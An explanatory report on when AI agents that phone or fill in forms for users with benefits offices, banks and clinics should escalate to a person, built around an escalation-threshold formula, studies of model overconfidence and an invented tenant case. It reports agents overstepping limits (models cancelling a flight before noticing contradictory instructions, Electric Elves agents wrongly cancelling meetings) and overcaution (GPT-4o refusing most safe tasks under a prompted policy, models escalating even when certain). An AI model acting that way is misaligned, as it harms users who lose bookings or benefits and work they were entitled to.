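# When AI agents dealing with institutions on a user's behalf should escalate to a human

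## What do these agents do, and who depends on them?

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a telephone line or a web browser. A user's agent phones, writes, fills in forms or uses accounts on behalf of a private person, the user, who bears the consequences. The institution it deals with may be a benefits office, a bank, a clinic or a cable company. During the autumn of 2026, Google, Meta and SpaceXSI (the company behind the Grok models) all offered consumers agents that telephone institutions for them.

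People mostly use these agents for dull work, such as booking an appointment, waiting on hold or disputing a bill. Sometimes an agent should stop and bring in a person because it lacks information or permission, or is making no progress. If it misjudges when to do this, a user who reads the transcript that evening and calls the institution back loses little, but one who cannot read the transcript, or who finds the account closed by then, may lose the appointment or the money.

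### How an agent makes a call or fills in a form

Google has been building these agents the longest. Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini* traces the technology to Duplex, a calling system from 2018. Google has now built Duplex into Tasks, the part of its Gemini assistant that does chores. GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026) explains that an early Duplex model trained on restaurant bookings needed many new examples before it could handle another type of business. The current system works from a written description of the job, including the alternatives the user would accept.

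A call through Tasks starts with that description. Gemini shows the user the number it will dial and the information it plans to share, and the user can add details, such as that half past seven would work as well as seven. The agent then calls, says that it is Google's AI assistant and that the call is recorded, and makes the request. If the person answering asks for something outside the plan, Gemini ends the call and reports back, and the user gets a summary and a transcript. Google uses separate audio and timing models to judge when to speak, since a pause may only mean that the receptionist is checking the diary. According to GeekRadar, Google's research post gives no success rate for noisy restaurants.

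TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* describes a September 2026 test of Google's calling feature for Pixel phones. Gemini worked through automated menus and waited on hold until a person answered, while the user followed a live transcript and could take over at any point. Being able to take over matters much more when calling an office with a forty-minute queue than when calling a restaurant, because an agent that hangs up to ask the user a question has to start waiting again.

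In a browser, the agent reads web pages, clicks and types. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, a help page that predates the service's November expansion, describes two arrangements. With a local browser, the agent works in Chrome on the user's own computer, which has to stay awake. It can reach every site where the user is already signed in and, with permission, can use saved passwords. With a remote browser, the agent works on a Google machine and continues after the user closes the laptop. If a website requires a sign-in, the task stops until the user takes over. In both, Google designed the agent to ask for confirmation before it sends messages, changes data, buys things or submits a web form.

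An institution's bot is the automated phone or chat system that the user's agent deals with, and the two may run on identical software. SpaceXSI (2026) put its own Grok Bot to work on its customer support desk, at first limiting it to internal notes and requiring human approval for every action that changed anything. The company reports that the bot absorbed a 175% rise in support tickets without new hires. A customer could in principle use the same product to pursue a complaint against the company. The two systems differ in whose interests they serve and in who has decided when a person should step in. A bank, for example, sets the rules by which its bot passes callers to staff, and the user's agent has to deal with those rules as they are, much as a human caller does.

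### What the products accept and refuse

Woodward's *Put Gemini to work for you* (2026) announced on 17 November that Google's task service was now free in six countries, with new features starting in the United States. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) lists the six as the US, Japan, Korea, Canada, Australia and India. It also repeats Woodward's own example, in which Gemini called two car dealerships at once, waited on hold and booked a service appointment in under five minutes.

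Phone calls are more restricted than the agent's other tasks. The user must be an adult in the United States with a personal Google account and a device set to English. The agent calls only verified US businesses, with further restrictions in some states, and businesses can opt out. It cannot give a card number or pay over the phone, so the user has to handle any request for a deposit.

Grok Bot takes on more combative work. *Grok Bot Can Now Make Phone Calls for You* (Hembree, 2026) describes a demonstration by the technology creator Peter Yang, whose agent spent about 25 minutes on the phone with the internet provider Comcast. The agent turned down three attempts to sell extra services, used a competitor's offer as leverage, and got Yang's approval before accepting the final terms. Yang put the saving at nearly $500 a year. This is a single self-reported success with a commercial bill,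 so it is weak evidence of how the agent would fare with a benefits office, which doesn't offer discounts or compete for customers.

Grok Bot's terms prohibit calls to emergency services, marketing calls and impersonation. EconoTimes' *Grok Adds Approval-Based Calling for Verified U.S. Users* reports that by 4 December users had to approve each call before it started and could join it or end it. Calls could also come from the user's own verified number instead of a temporary one, which may help where an institution checks the caller's number against its records. Paid plans start at $30 a month, according to Hembree. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) notes that calls have no separate fee, but long ones use up the subscriber's weekly allowance. It adds that users remain legally responsible for what the agent does during calls.

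Meta's Muse makes calls for US subscribers who pay at least $20 a month. *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) lists restaurants, insurers and cable companies among the institutions it can call. During testing, some businesses hung up once they realised they were talking to an AI, and Meta had human contractors place some of the calls. *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the use of contractors and the privacy objections of Meta's staff.

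Appointments are the most widely supported task, and all three companies support them or something close to them. Grok and Muse also both handle questions about insurance cover. The examples rarely include public offices. One exception is the DMV, the American office for driving licences and vehicle registration. *Muse тепер може здійснювати дзвінки до компаній США* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, named it among the calls people would gladly give away. Gemini is restricted to verified businesses, and it is unclear whether a benefits office would qualify.

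Some agents reach banking by a different route. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot adds team workspaces, Plaid finance tools, and voice calls* (2026) reports that Grok Bot can search and manage a user's finances through Plaid, a service that connects apps to bank accounts.

Google is more cautious about private matters, though it mostly relies on advice. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* tells users to avoid the feature for emergencies or tasks involving sensitive information, and the page on the browser agent gives similar advice. This doesn't block a user from having the agent file a benefits claim. But a claim is almost entirely sensitive information (income, savings, health, who lives in the home), so a user who followed the advice strictly would not use the agent for the forms that are hardest to fill in alone.

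### Escalation, handoff, failing interactions and lockouts

Escalation is the agent's decision to stop acting alone and bring in a person. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) advertises something similar, with bots that "bring people in when a decision requires their judgment". A handoff is the transfer of the task and its state to that person. The state is everything the person needs to carry on, including what the agent has tried, what the institution answered, and what is due and when. A failing interaction is an interaction with an institution that is unlikely to reach the user's goal if it continues unchanged. A lockout is the user's temporary or permanent loss of access to an account, a claim, an appointment or a channel.

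| | Appointments | Benefits | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | The clinic has only a slot in a town forty miles away, and the agent asks the user before accepting it. | A form asks whether a lodger belongs to the household, and the agent stops to ask the user. | The bank wants confirmation of a transfer that the agent knows nothing about, and the agent rings the user. |
| Handoff | The agent passes the call to the user's daughter, along with the two dates on offer. | The agent sends an adviser the half-finished form, the reference number and the deadline. | The agent connects the user to the fraud team and tells her what the team has asked so far. |
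| Failing interaction | The phone menu returns the agent to the same option for the third time. | The upload page keeps rejecting the same bank statement. | The bank's chat bot answers every question about a frozen card with instructions for ordering a new one. |
| Lockout | The clinic cancels the booking because nobody answered its confirmation call. | The office closes the claim because the form came late. | The bank blocks the online account after several wrong passwords. |

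An agent can escalate to the user without handing over the whole task. The user may answer one question on a form, such as whether they have a lodger, and leave the rest to the agent. A failing interaction can go unnoticed for a long time, because a phone menu can sound normal even if it will never connect the caller to anyone.

### Who has limited digital access

Someone has limited digital access if they lack the device, connection, skills, confidence or ability to use an online service unaided. Official statistics count these barriers separately, in different years and by different definitions. The counts overlap because one person often faces several barriers at once. Some of the figures below are old, and newer rounds of the same surveys may give different results.

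Lack of a device or a connection is now the smaller problem. According to the British government's Digital Inclusion Action Plan of February 2025, 1.6 million people live offline. In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration found in 2023 that about 83% of people aged three and over used the internet. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 93% of households had internet access in the same year.

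Lack of skills affects far more people. Only 56% of EU residents aged 16 to 74 had at least basic digital skills in 2023 by Eurostat's measure, and about 28% of those aged 65 to 74 did. The British plan placed around a quarter of the population at the lowest level of digital capability. The National Center for Education Statistics classed 16% of US adults as not digitally literate, using data from 2012. Eurostat's measure counts activities that people report across five areas, so someone who never edits a file can fall short of the basic level and still manage an online form. Even so, the gap between the 7% of households offline and the 44% of people without basic skills is too wide to be an artefact of the measure, and most people in the EU who struggle with online services own a device that can go online.

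Both groups include disabled people. The Office for National Statistics found that 56% of British adults who did not use the internet in 2017 were disabled, against roughly 22% of the population. In a 2021 survey by the Pew Research Center, 62% of disabled Americans owned a desktop or laptop computer, compared with 81% of other adults.

Language is a separate barrier, since a person may be skilled with a phone and still unable to read the form on it. In the 2021 census, about one million people in England and Wales could not speak English well or at all. According to Census Bureau surveys, around 8% of people aged five and over in the US speak English less than "very well". The EU has 24 official languages, so the barrier there depends on which one the office uses. People who face this barrier could benefit most from an agent that translates, but Gemini's calls require a device set to English.

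### What missed paperwork costs

The largest measured loss of this kind comes from Medicaid, the state-administered public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. During the pandemic, states kept people enrolled without the usual checks. States resumed the checks from April 2023, and by the autumn of 2024 they had removed more than 25 million people. KFF, a health policy research organisation that compiled the states' data, attributed about 69% of the removals to procedural reasons. These people were removed because a form wasn't returned, a letter went to an old address or the office lacked a document, not because the state had found them ineligible.

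That 69% measures how often a public programme ends a person's coverage over an unfinished step without deciding whether the person qualifies. Not everyone in that group was wrongly cut off, because some had found other insurance and didn't complete the form, and others would have failed the check anyway.

Arkansas came closer to an online-only process. From June 2018 the state required some Medicaid recipients to report 80 hours a month of work or similar activity, and for the first months they could report only through a website. Around 18,000 people lost coverage before a federal court stopped the policy in March 2019. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2019) found no rise in employment, and estimated that more than 95% of the people the policy targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. About a third of those subject to the rule had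 heard nothing about it. The website was therefore one of several causes, and the study doesn't show how many of the 18,000 would have kept their coverage if they could have reported by telephone.

In both episodes, the harm came from steps that nobody completed. An agent that gets stuck and gives up on a form without telling anyone, or waits for an answer that never comes, adds another unfinished step.

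### Why taking over the screen may fail

Product designers' usual remedy is to give control back to the user. In Google's browser agent, the user opens the task's work panel, clicks on the remote browser, hovers over its picture, clicks "Take over task" twice, completes the step and then clicks to return control. The user enters passwords and payment details at this stage, which is sound security because it keeps them out of the chat and ensures that a person performs the most sensitive step.

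It also assumes that the user will notice the request, on a device with a screen, before the website's session runs out. She has to be able to see the page, understand what to do and have the password, which a relative may have chosen when setting up the account. If the site texts a code, she also needs the phone that receives it. Google may later delete saved browser data to protect privacy, and she then has to sign in again.

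Google's help page describes the user's active supervision as the most important protection against risk. But many people with limited digital access turned to an agent because they could not do the things that supervision requires.

Taking over a phone call is easier than taking over a browser, since the user only has to talk, but several of the phone products put the transcript and the button for joining the call on a screen. The larger problem is that a takeover requires the user both to operate the service and to make the decision. A woman who can't use a council website may know exactly what she pays in rent and whether she wants to appeal. If the agent phones her to ask, she can decide without using the website, although the agent still needs a lawful way past the sign-in page.

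### The case that agents widen access

None of this shows that such users would be better off without agents. Agents should be compared with what happens to these users now, and the Medicaid figures suggest that often nothing gets done and they then receive a letter ending their coverage.

Researchers at the universities of Manchester, Queensland, Oxford, Cambridge and Heriot-Watt make the case for "personal AI agents" in the *Journal of Service Management*. According to About Manchester's summary, they argue that companies have so far used AI mainly for their own ends, and that these agents could shift some power back to people who feel overwhelmed or excluded. The examples are an older person choosing an energy tariff, a patient juggling several appointments and a parent navigating the benefits system. In each, the agent interprets information, suggests choices and tells the provider the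 decision. The four roles the researchers outline include a "service organiser" that coordinates everyday tasks and a "protective" system that safeguards the user's interests and flags risks. The researchers also say that illness, money trouble or a language barrier can make almost anyone vulnerable. This fits the overlapping figures above better than treating "the digitally excluded" as a fixed group.

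The study reviews earlier research and proposes a design framework, so the benefits it describes (better access, less stress, simpler decisions) are predictions, though reasonable ones. An agent that reads a twelve-page letter aloud and identifies the page that matters would help many people, even if it never filled in a form. The protective role is harder to fulfil, because an agent can only protect a user if it recognises when its own efforts are putting her at risk.

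Propel, an American company that makes an app for people on food benefits, published articles in 2026 on whether AI agents can help people apply for SNAP (the federal food assistance programme) and on voice as the default interface.

Voice matters here because it lets people use an agent without a screen. Steele (2026), in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*, reports that people can now give Gemini tasks by text message or email. But Newsroom America describes texting as a feature for Android and iOS, so it may be of little use to someone with an older handset. For now, the consumer products suit people who have a recent smartphone, speak English, live in the United States and, in many cases, can pay a monthly fee. The technology doesn't require these limits, and a council, charity or public library could offer an agent on different terms.

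### A tenant with ten days

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it.

A 74-year-old woman in an English town rents a two-bedroom flat. Her local council pays her Housing Benefit, which covers most of the rent. The council has written that it is reviewing her claim and needs proof of her rent, pension and savings within ten days. If she misses the deadline, it may suspend payment. The letter gives a website address and a telephone number, and the council's bot answers calls to that number.

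Her mobile phone only makes calls and sends texts. Two years ago her nephew used his own email address to open an account for her on the council's website, and she does not know the password. Her bank statements arrive by post and are in a drawer. Her hearing is good, she is sharp about money, and she dislikes being a nuisance.

She could not use any of the products described above, because the calling features reach only American numbers and, according to Google's help page, its browser agent was not available in the United Kingdom. Suppose a local charity runs a user's agent that she can ring from her own phone. It can telephone the council, fill in web forms and ring her back. She calls it on the day the letter comes, reads the letter aloud and asks it to sort the matter out. Near the end of the call she mentions that her grandson has been sleeping in the spare room since last month.

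## When is it better to escalate than to carry on?

An agent should escalate when carrying on alone would probably be worse than bringing in a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) turns this idea into a formula and uses it to test language models.

### The basic rule

Suppose the agent succeeds with probability p if it carries on. Success costs nothing and failure costs c_w, the error cost. Bringing in a person costs c_l, which covers that person's time and effort, and for the moment the person always gets it right. Carrying on then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w, while escalating costs c_l. Escalating is cheaper when

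c_l < (1 − p) × c_w

which rearranges to

p < 1 − c_l / c_w.

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold, the estimated chance of success below which the agent should escalate. If an error is four times as bad as taking up the person's time, the threshold is 75%. If it is twenty times as bad, the threshold is 95%. Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to value a missed appointment in pounds.

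The agent has to estimate p. If its estimate is always 10 points too high and the threshold is 75%, it carries on whenever p is actually between 65% and 75%. These are missed escalations, because the agent should have brought in a person. An estimate that is too low produces needless escalations, where the agent brings in a person when it could safely have carried on.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. It rises slowly at first, because a case just below the threshold has almost the same expected cost whichever way the agent decides. Wrong decisions on cases far below the threshold add much more. If the true chances are spread evenly over the range, doubling the bias quadruples the extra cost.

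### How eight models behaved

The experiment tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four families (Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral). In the four main tasks, drawn from records of human decisions, the models predicted whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A secondary check used moral dilemmas for self-driving cars.

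In each trial, the model read a case and a sentence stating how often a simple statistical rule was right in such cases. The model made its prediction, saw that prediction again, and chose whether to act on it or escalate. All eight models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but their escalation rates started at very different levels. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a line to each model's escalation rates to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

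These thresholds ran from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if it were certain to be right. The paper's introduction mistakenly describes low thresholds as a preference for escalating, but its results section describes them correctly. Thresholds did not consistently rise or fall with model size, since the larger Qwen model had a higher threshold than the smaller one and the larger GPT-5 model had a lower one. The two GPT-5 models differed by 38 percentage points, so a company that swapped one for the other could greatly change how often its agent asks for help without changing the agent's instructions.

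To measure confidence, the researchers removed the signal and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. This estimate was too high in 201 of 304 pairs of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it was as much as 38 points too low on loans and 27 points too high on Wikipedia comments. The measure is indirect, so a model that escalates for reasons unrelated to confidence will look underconfident.

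The next test checked whether the models could do better when a prompt told them that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating. Some runs also allowed more reasoning. The table gives the share of choices that matched the correct threshold of 75%.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With cost prompt | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
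| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The introduction reports that cost prompts alone had no effect, which is roughly true of Qwen but not of GPT-5-mini.

Fine-tuning, meaning further training on selected examples, worked best. The researchers trained the small Qwen model on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly in nearly every test, including on the film task, which was not in its training. Without the signal, its accuracy fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as escalating. In those tests it made up an accuracy figure, typically 75% to 85%, and then calculated correctly from it. Councils don't tell agents their chance of success, so this training leaves the harder part of the problem, estimating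 that chance, unsolved.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its tasks left out information the agent needed. Training improved one model's judgement of when to ask, and the improvement carried over to other domains.

These eight models are no longer the newest, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on current ones. Two slightly earlier studies also found overconfidence, but their findings seem to conflict on whether models act on their estimates. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, 2025) offered models a series of coding contracts that paid a dollar for success and charged a dollar for failure. Every model overestimated its chances, but its choices were roughly rational given those estimates. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, 2026) varied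 the penalty for a wrong answer from a tenth of the reward for a right one to a hundred times that reward, and the models still answered almost every question.

The two results are compatible if models can handle even stakes but fail to raise their threshold when the stakes are lopsided, as they are in a benefits claim.

Wang and colleagues also tried applying the threshold outside the model, by comparing its stated confidence with the correct cut-off and overriding its choice. All ten models then scored better on a set of very hard questions, but still below the zero they would have earned by never answering. The override did not correct the models' inflated confidence.

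### When the person may fail too

The basic rule assumes that the person the agent escalates to never fails. Older work on classifiers made a similar simplification. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow (1970) with the first cost-based model of a classifier that may decline to decide. In the standard version, declining carries a fixed penalty.

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected that a fixed penalty for handing over a decision doesn't account for who takes over. They imagine a model that is poor at spotting a type of melanoma without pigment, working with a doctor who is even worse at it. The model should then decide despite its doubts. They called their alternative "learning to defer" and showed that the older approach is the special case in which the human's expected loss is always the same.

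*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives a method for training two functions together from samples of an expert's decisions. One makes predictions, and the other decides whether the model or the expert should predict. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which all errors count equally and deferring carries no penalty, so the model should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) uses a more general loss, which combines the expert's error with a penalty that can vary from case to case.

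A user's agent needs the same correction. Let q be the chance that the person resolves the matter, and d the cost of waiting for them. Escalating now costs c_l + d + (1 − q) × c_w, because the person may fail as well. This is less than the cost of carrying on when

p < q − (c_l + d) / c_w.

When q is 1 and d is 0, the extended rule reduces to the basic rule. The extended rule is not in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's paper. It is offered here as a new application of a known form, which Shaikh (2026) derived in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* for a small model that hands a problem to a larger one. In Shaikh's version, a single penalty covers both the extra computing and the delay.

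The extended rule makes the simplifying assumption that a failure does the same harm whoever causes it. But a council might forgive a late form more readily if an adviser sent it than if an agent did. If failures by the person do less harm than failures by the agent, the threshold should be higher than the formula gives.

### Applying the rule to the tenant

In the tenant's case, suppose losing her Housing Benefit for some weeks counts as 40 units of harm, a helper's time as 4 and the wait as 2 (these numbers are invented). Then (c_l + d) / c_w is 6/40, or 0.15.

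If the charity has a benefits adviser who settles 95% of such reviews, the threshold is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. If the only person available is her nephew, who has never dealt with a benefits review and would succeed 60% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.45. The table shows the expected costs.

| Agent's chance of success | Carry on | Hand over to adviser | Hand over to nephew |
|---|---|---|---|
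| 0.30 | 28 | 8 | 22 |
| 0.60 | 16 | 8 | 22 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 8 | 22 |

At 0.60, the agent should hand over to the adviser if there is one. If there isn't, it should carry on rather than hand over to the nephew. An instruction to ask for help when unsure doesn't distinguish between these situations, because the agent is equally unsure in both.

A single task can also have several thresholds. The tenant has mentioned that her grandson sleeps in the spare room, and the form has a question about who lives in the flat. While she is still on the phone, asking her takes a minute and requires no waiting. With q at 0.99, c_l at 0.5 and d at 0, the threshold is about 0.98, so the agent should ask her unless it is almost certain of the answer.

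The threshold is less sensitive to how bad a failure is than one might expect. Doubling c_w to 80 raises the adviser's threshold from 0.80 to about 0.88, and halving it to 20 lowers the threshold to 0.65. An error in q moves the threshold by the same amount, so if the agent took the nephew to be as good as the adviser, its threshold would be 35 points too high.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

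As failure becomes more costly, the threshold rises towards q but never passes it. With c_w at 400, the adviser's threshold is about 0.94. If the agent's chance of success is above q, the rule favours going ahead even when the harm would be permanent, because the person would be more likely to cause it. That is sound if one of them has to act now, but often neither does, and the agent can postpone the irreversible step while it finds out more.

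In Shaikh's analysis, each further step gives the agent more evidence about whether it will succeed, and it can still escalate afterwards. It should therefore be somewhat slower to escalate than a simple comparison of handing over now with finishing alone would suggest. This reason to continue disappears at a step the agent cannot reverse. The tenant's agent can safely read the council's guidance, list the missing papers and draft the form, but it should apply the threshold strictly just before submitting anything.

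Current models don't reliably draw this distinction. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, several of them newer than those in *Act or Escalate?*, on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should complete and one where it should refuse or ask. A judging model classed 63.0% of responses as refusals when the task would change something and 62.0% when it only called for information, so a higher c_w barely affected what the models did. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

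### Deadlines and people who don't answer

The tenant loses little if the adviser takes an afternoon to reply on the first day, but the same wait on the ninth day could make her miss the deadline. If d rises to 20, the adviser's threshold falls to 0.35, and the rule favours carrying on alone even with poor odds. That may be the best choice left on day nine, but the agent should have escalated earlier. Because the rule compares only the options available now, the agent also has to look ahead.

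*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes escalation failures in Electric Elves, an office system from the early 2000s in which each researcher had a software agent that could reschedule meetings. At first, an agent that had passed a decision to its user waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The designers then set a five-minute limit, after which the agent decided by itself. On one occasion, an agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit ran out. Another agent, which had generalised too far from a few examples, cancelled a meeting with the division director.

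The designers replaced these rules with plans that could pass control back and forth several times. The plans were based on how likely a person was to respond by a given time, how quickly the harm from waiting grew, and whether the agent could gain time by postponing the meeting. The designers reported that the agents then made sensible decisions over several months of daily use. The tenant's agent could also gain time by asking the council for an extension on the first day.

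The threshold also rises if the agent can take the task back. Suppose the adviser replies in time with probability 0.7, and then succeeds 95% of the time. If the agent hands over and does nothing more, q is only about 0.67 and the threshold is about 0.52. If the agent takes the task back when no reply comes, the tenant loses only the effort and the time spent waiting, and the threshold is 0.95 − 6 / (0.7 × 40), or about 0.74. An agent that follows up can therefore ask for help much more readily, provided its own chances haven't fallen in the meantime.

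The agent can also keep working while it waits for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that submit a question, continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, and withdraw the question if they find the answer themselves. It shows that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner. The tenant's agent could leave the adviser a message on the first day and go through the bank statements with the tenant by phone while it waits.

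### Who bears the costs

The formula adds the adviser's hours to the tenant's lost rent as if one person bore both. Whoever sets the numbers can therefore bias the result. Suppose a company counts only its own costs. A failed claim costs it 5 units because the customer cancels her subscription, while handing over to its staff still costs 6. The threshold is then below zero, so the agent never escalates.

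Companies do calculate this way. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) built a system that decides when a person should review an AI's content moderation. They priced an undetected error by the revenue the business would lose as customers left. That makes sense for a business deciding how much to spend on reviewers. For a benefits agent, this measure would leave out the user's rent, so c_w should measure the user's loss from the failure.

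The user may also misjudge the downsides of escalating. The tenant dislikes being a nuisance and might well tell the agent not to bother anybody. If the agent judged those downsides by remarks like this, it would escalate too rarely, and she would bear the consequences.

Requests also burden the helper, and the burden can grow with each one, since people who receive too many tend to approve them without reading. When an adviser has thirty clients, time spent on one also delays the others. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that when several tasks share one person, no policy that treats each task separately is always optimal. In their simulations, a policy that estimated how pairs of tasks delay each other cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three standard rules for when to ask. A charity that gave each client's agent its own threshold for asking could easily overload its adviser,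 even if every threshold looked reasonable by itself.

### When nobody knows the chances

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of case.

The errors can be very large. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents that succeeded on 22% of tasks predicted success on 77%. With only the nephew available, such an agent would carry on, because 0.77 is above the threshold of 0.45. Its expected cost would be about 31 units, against 22 for handing over. With the adviser available, it would narrowly choose to escalate, because the threshold would be 0.80. A good helper gives some protection against overconfidence by raising the threshold.

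Asking the model how sure it is may not help much. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with whether they chose to answer and whether they were right. For Google's Gemma 3 on a set of factual questions, confidence was much more strongly related to choosing to answer (effect size 0.351) than to being right (0.002).

Past results are a better source. Bachar and colleagues trained a small separate model to predict, from the main model's outputs, whether its answer was correct. They then tested different cut-offs on cases kept out of training and chose the cheapest. Shaikh argues that improving calibration (making sure that cases rated at 70% succeed about 70% of the time) helps more than using a cleverer decision rule. Both methods need many past cases with known outcomes.

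A content moderator can collect such cases quickly, but a benefits agent may wait weeks to learn whether the council accepted the papers. It may never hear from users who gave up, and users with limited digital access are probably the least able to report that something went wrong. Counting silence as success would overstate the agent's chances of succeeding for these users.

A charity starting out would do better to sort cases into a few broad groups than to rely on a precise-looking percentage. It could count how often reviews succeed when all the papers are ready, and separately how often they succeed when the household has changed. The tenant may belong in the second group because of her grandson.

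### Thresholds and fixed triggers

A fixed trigger makes the agent escalate whenever a listed condition occurs, however likely the agent thinks it is to succeed. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) tested three conditions: the agent lacks a required piece of information, it can't confirm the current state of affairs, or it is about to make a binding commitment without explicit approval. A program outside the model checked for these conditions before each action, so the model could not skip this step.

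The test covered seven models and 144 simulated scenarios from personnel work and computer operations. On their own, the models held back in 51% to 80% of the hazardous scenarios, compared with 88% to 91% with the checks. Writing the policy into the prompt had erratic effects. GPT-4o completed 79% of the safe tasks with no policy, 4% with the policy in its prompt and 92% with the checks.

These figures probably overstate how well the checks work. The researchers built the hazardous scenarios around the same three conditions that the program checked for, so the results are little evidence of how the checks would handle other hazards. There were only 24 safe scenarios, and the approval check relied on another model's judgement.

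Fixed triggers work better for errors that are rare, serious and easy to recognise in advance, where the agent has too few past cases to estimate its chances. One example is a password attempt that could block the account if it fails. A threshold works better for frequent decisions with modest stakes and quick feedback, such as whether to try a phone menu again or accept an appointment twenty minutes later than planned. A fixed rule for every such choice would either interrupt the user too often or let the agent carry on for too long.

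Fixed triggers also don't depend on who is available, so an agent that must always stop for the adviser will stop even if the adviser is on leave until after the deadline. The agent therefore also needs an instruction for when nobody answers. The cancelled research meeting shows that "decide alone after five minutes" is a poor instruction, and asking for more time is usually safer.

Scerri and colleagues eventually combined the two approaches. Their agents calculated when to hand over, and users could add constraints that forbade or required particular actions. The same arrangement would suit a benefits agent. It would have triggers for steps that commit the user or endanger her access, and a threshold for everything else. While models remain this overconfident, the list of triggers should be fairly long. The tenant's agent would then check with her before declaring who lives in the flat,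 even if it estimated a 99% chance of being right. It would use the threshold to decide whether to ring the council again or pass the matter to the adviser.

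## Which decisions belong to the user however confident the agent is?

The escalation threshold shows only whether the agent or a helper is more likely to get an answer right, not who is entitled to give it.

A benefits office requires a signature because it wants a person to vouch that the form's contents are true. An agent can't provide that by signing for the user, even if it can predict perfectly which forms she would sign. Other decisions have no right answer to predict. For example, whether to drop an appeal depends on how much the user minds waiting another three months, and she may not know that until someone asks her.

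An agent gets its authority from the user's permission. The user can give permission in advance, which works if she can foresee what she is agreeing to, or she can confirm a particular step just before the agent takes it. The table shows a proposed division for six common decisions.

| Decision | What prior permission can cover | When the agent needs fresh confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal declarations and signatures | Preparing the form and reading out the declaration | Every time, once the form is final |
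| Facts that affect eligibility | Copying facts that the user has recently confirmed | Any new, changed or doubtful fact |
| Payments | A named payee, up to a set amount, until a set date | A new payee, a higher amount or different terms |
| Disclosure of sensitive data | Sending listed documents to a named institution for one purpose | A new recipient, or a request for more data |
| Changes to contact details | Finding out which details the institution holds | Every change |
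| Withdrawal of a claim or appeal | Asking what withdrawal would mean | Every time |

The legal basis for leaving a decision to the user is clearest for signatures. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires an adult in the household to certify, under penalty of perjury, that a SNAP application is true. However, the household can file the application with only a name, an address and a signature, and complete it later. If time is short, an agent could therefore help the user sign and file this minimum immediately, then go through the remaining questions with her.

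A mistake in an eligibility fact, even one that looks like a clerical detail, can put the household in debt. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), every adult who was in the household when SNAP overpaid it is responsible for repaying the money, so an adult grandson who had never spoken to the agent could owe money because of its error.

Asking the user for a yes or no may not be enough. The tenant knows that her grandson sleeps in the spare room, but may not know whether the council would count him as living there or as a visitor. An adult relative who lives with her can reduce her Housing Benefit. The agent should ask when he arrived and whether he has another home, and leave the classification to the adviser or the council.

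Sharing data with an agent doesn't give it permission to pass the data on. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its guide to how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who shares their income and Social Security number and asks whether they qualify for a tax credit. The model finds a website that offers instant verification if both are included in the web address. OpenAI's preferred response is to ignore that site and look for official guidance. Bringing in a helper can also disclose sensitive data. The tenant may be happy to show her savings to the charity's adviser but not to her nephew.

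Contact details determine who receives every later letter and security code. The charity's agent could make its work easier by replacing the nephew's email address with the charity's, but the tenant would then depend on the charity for news of her claim.

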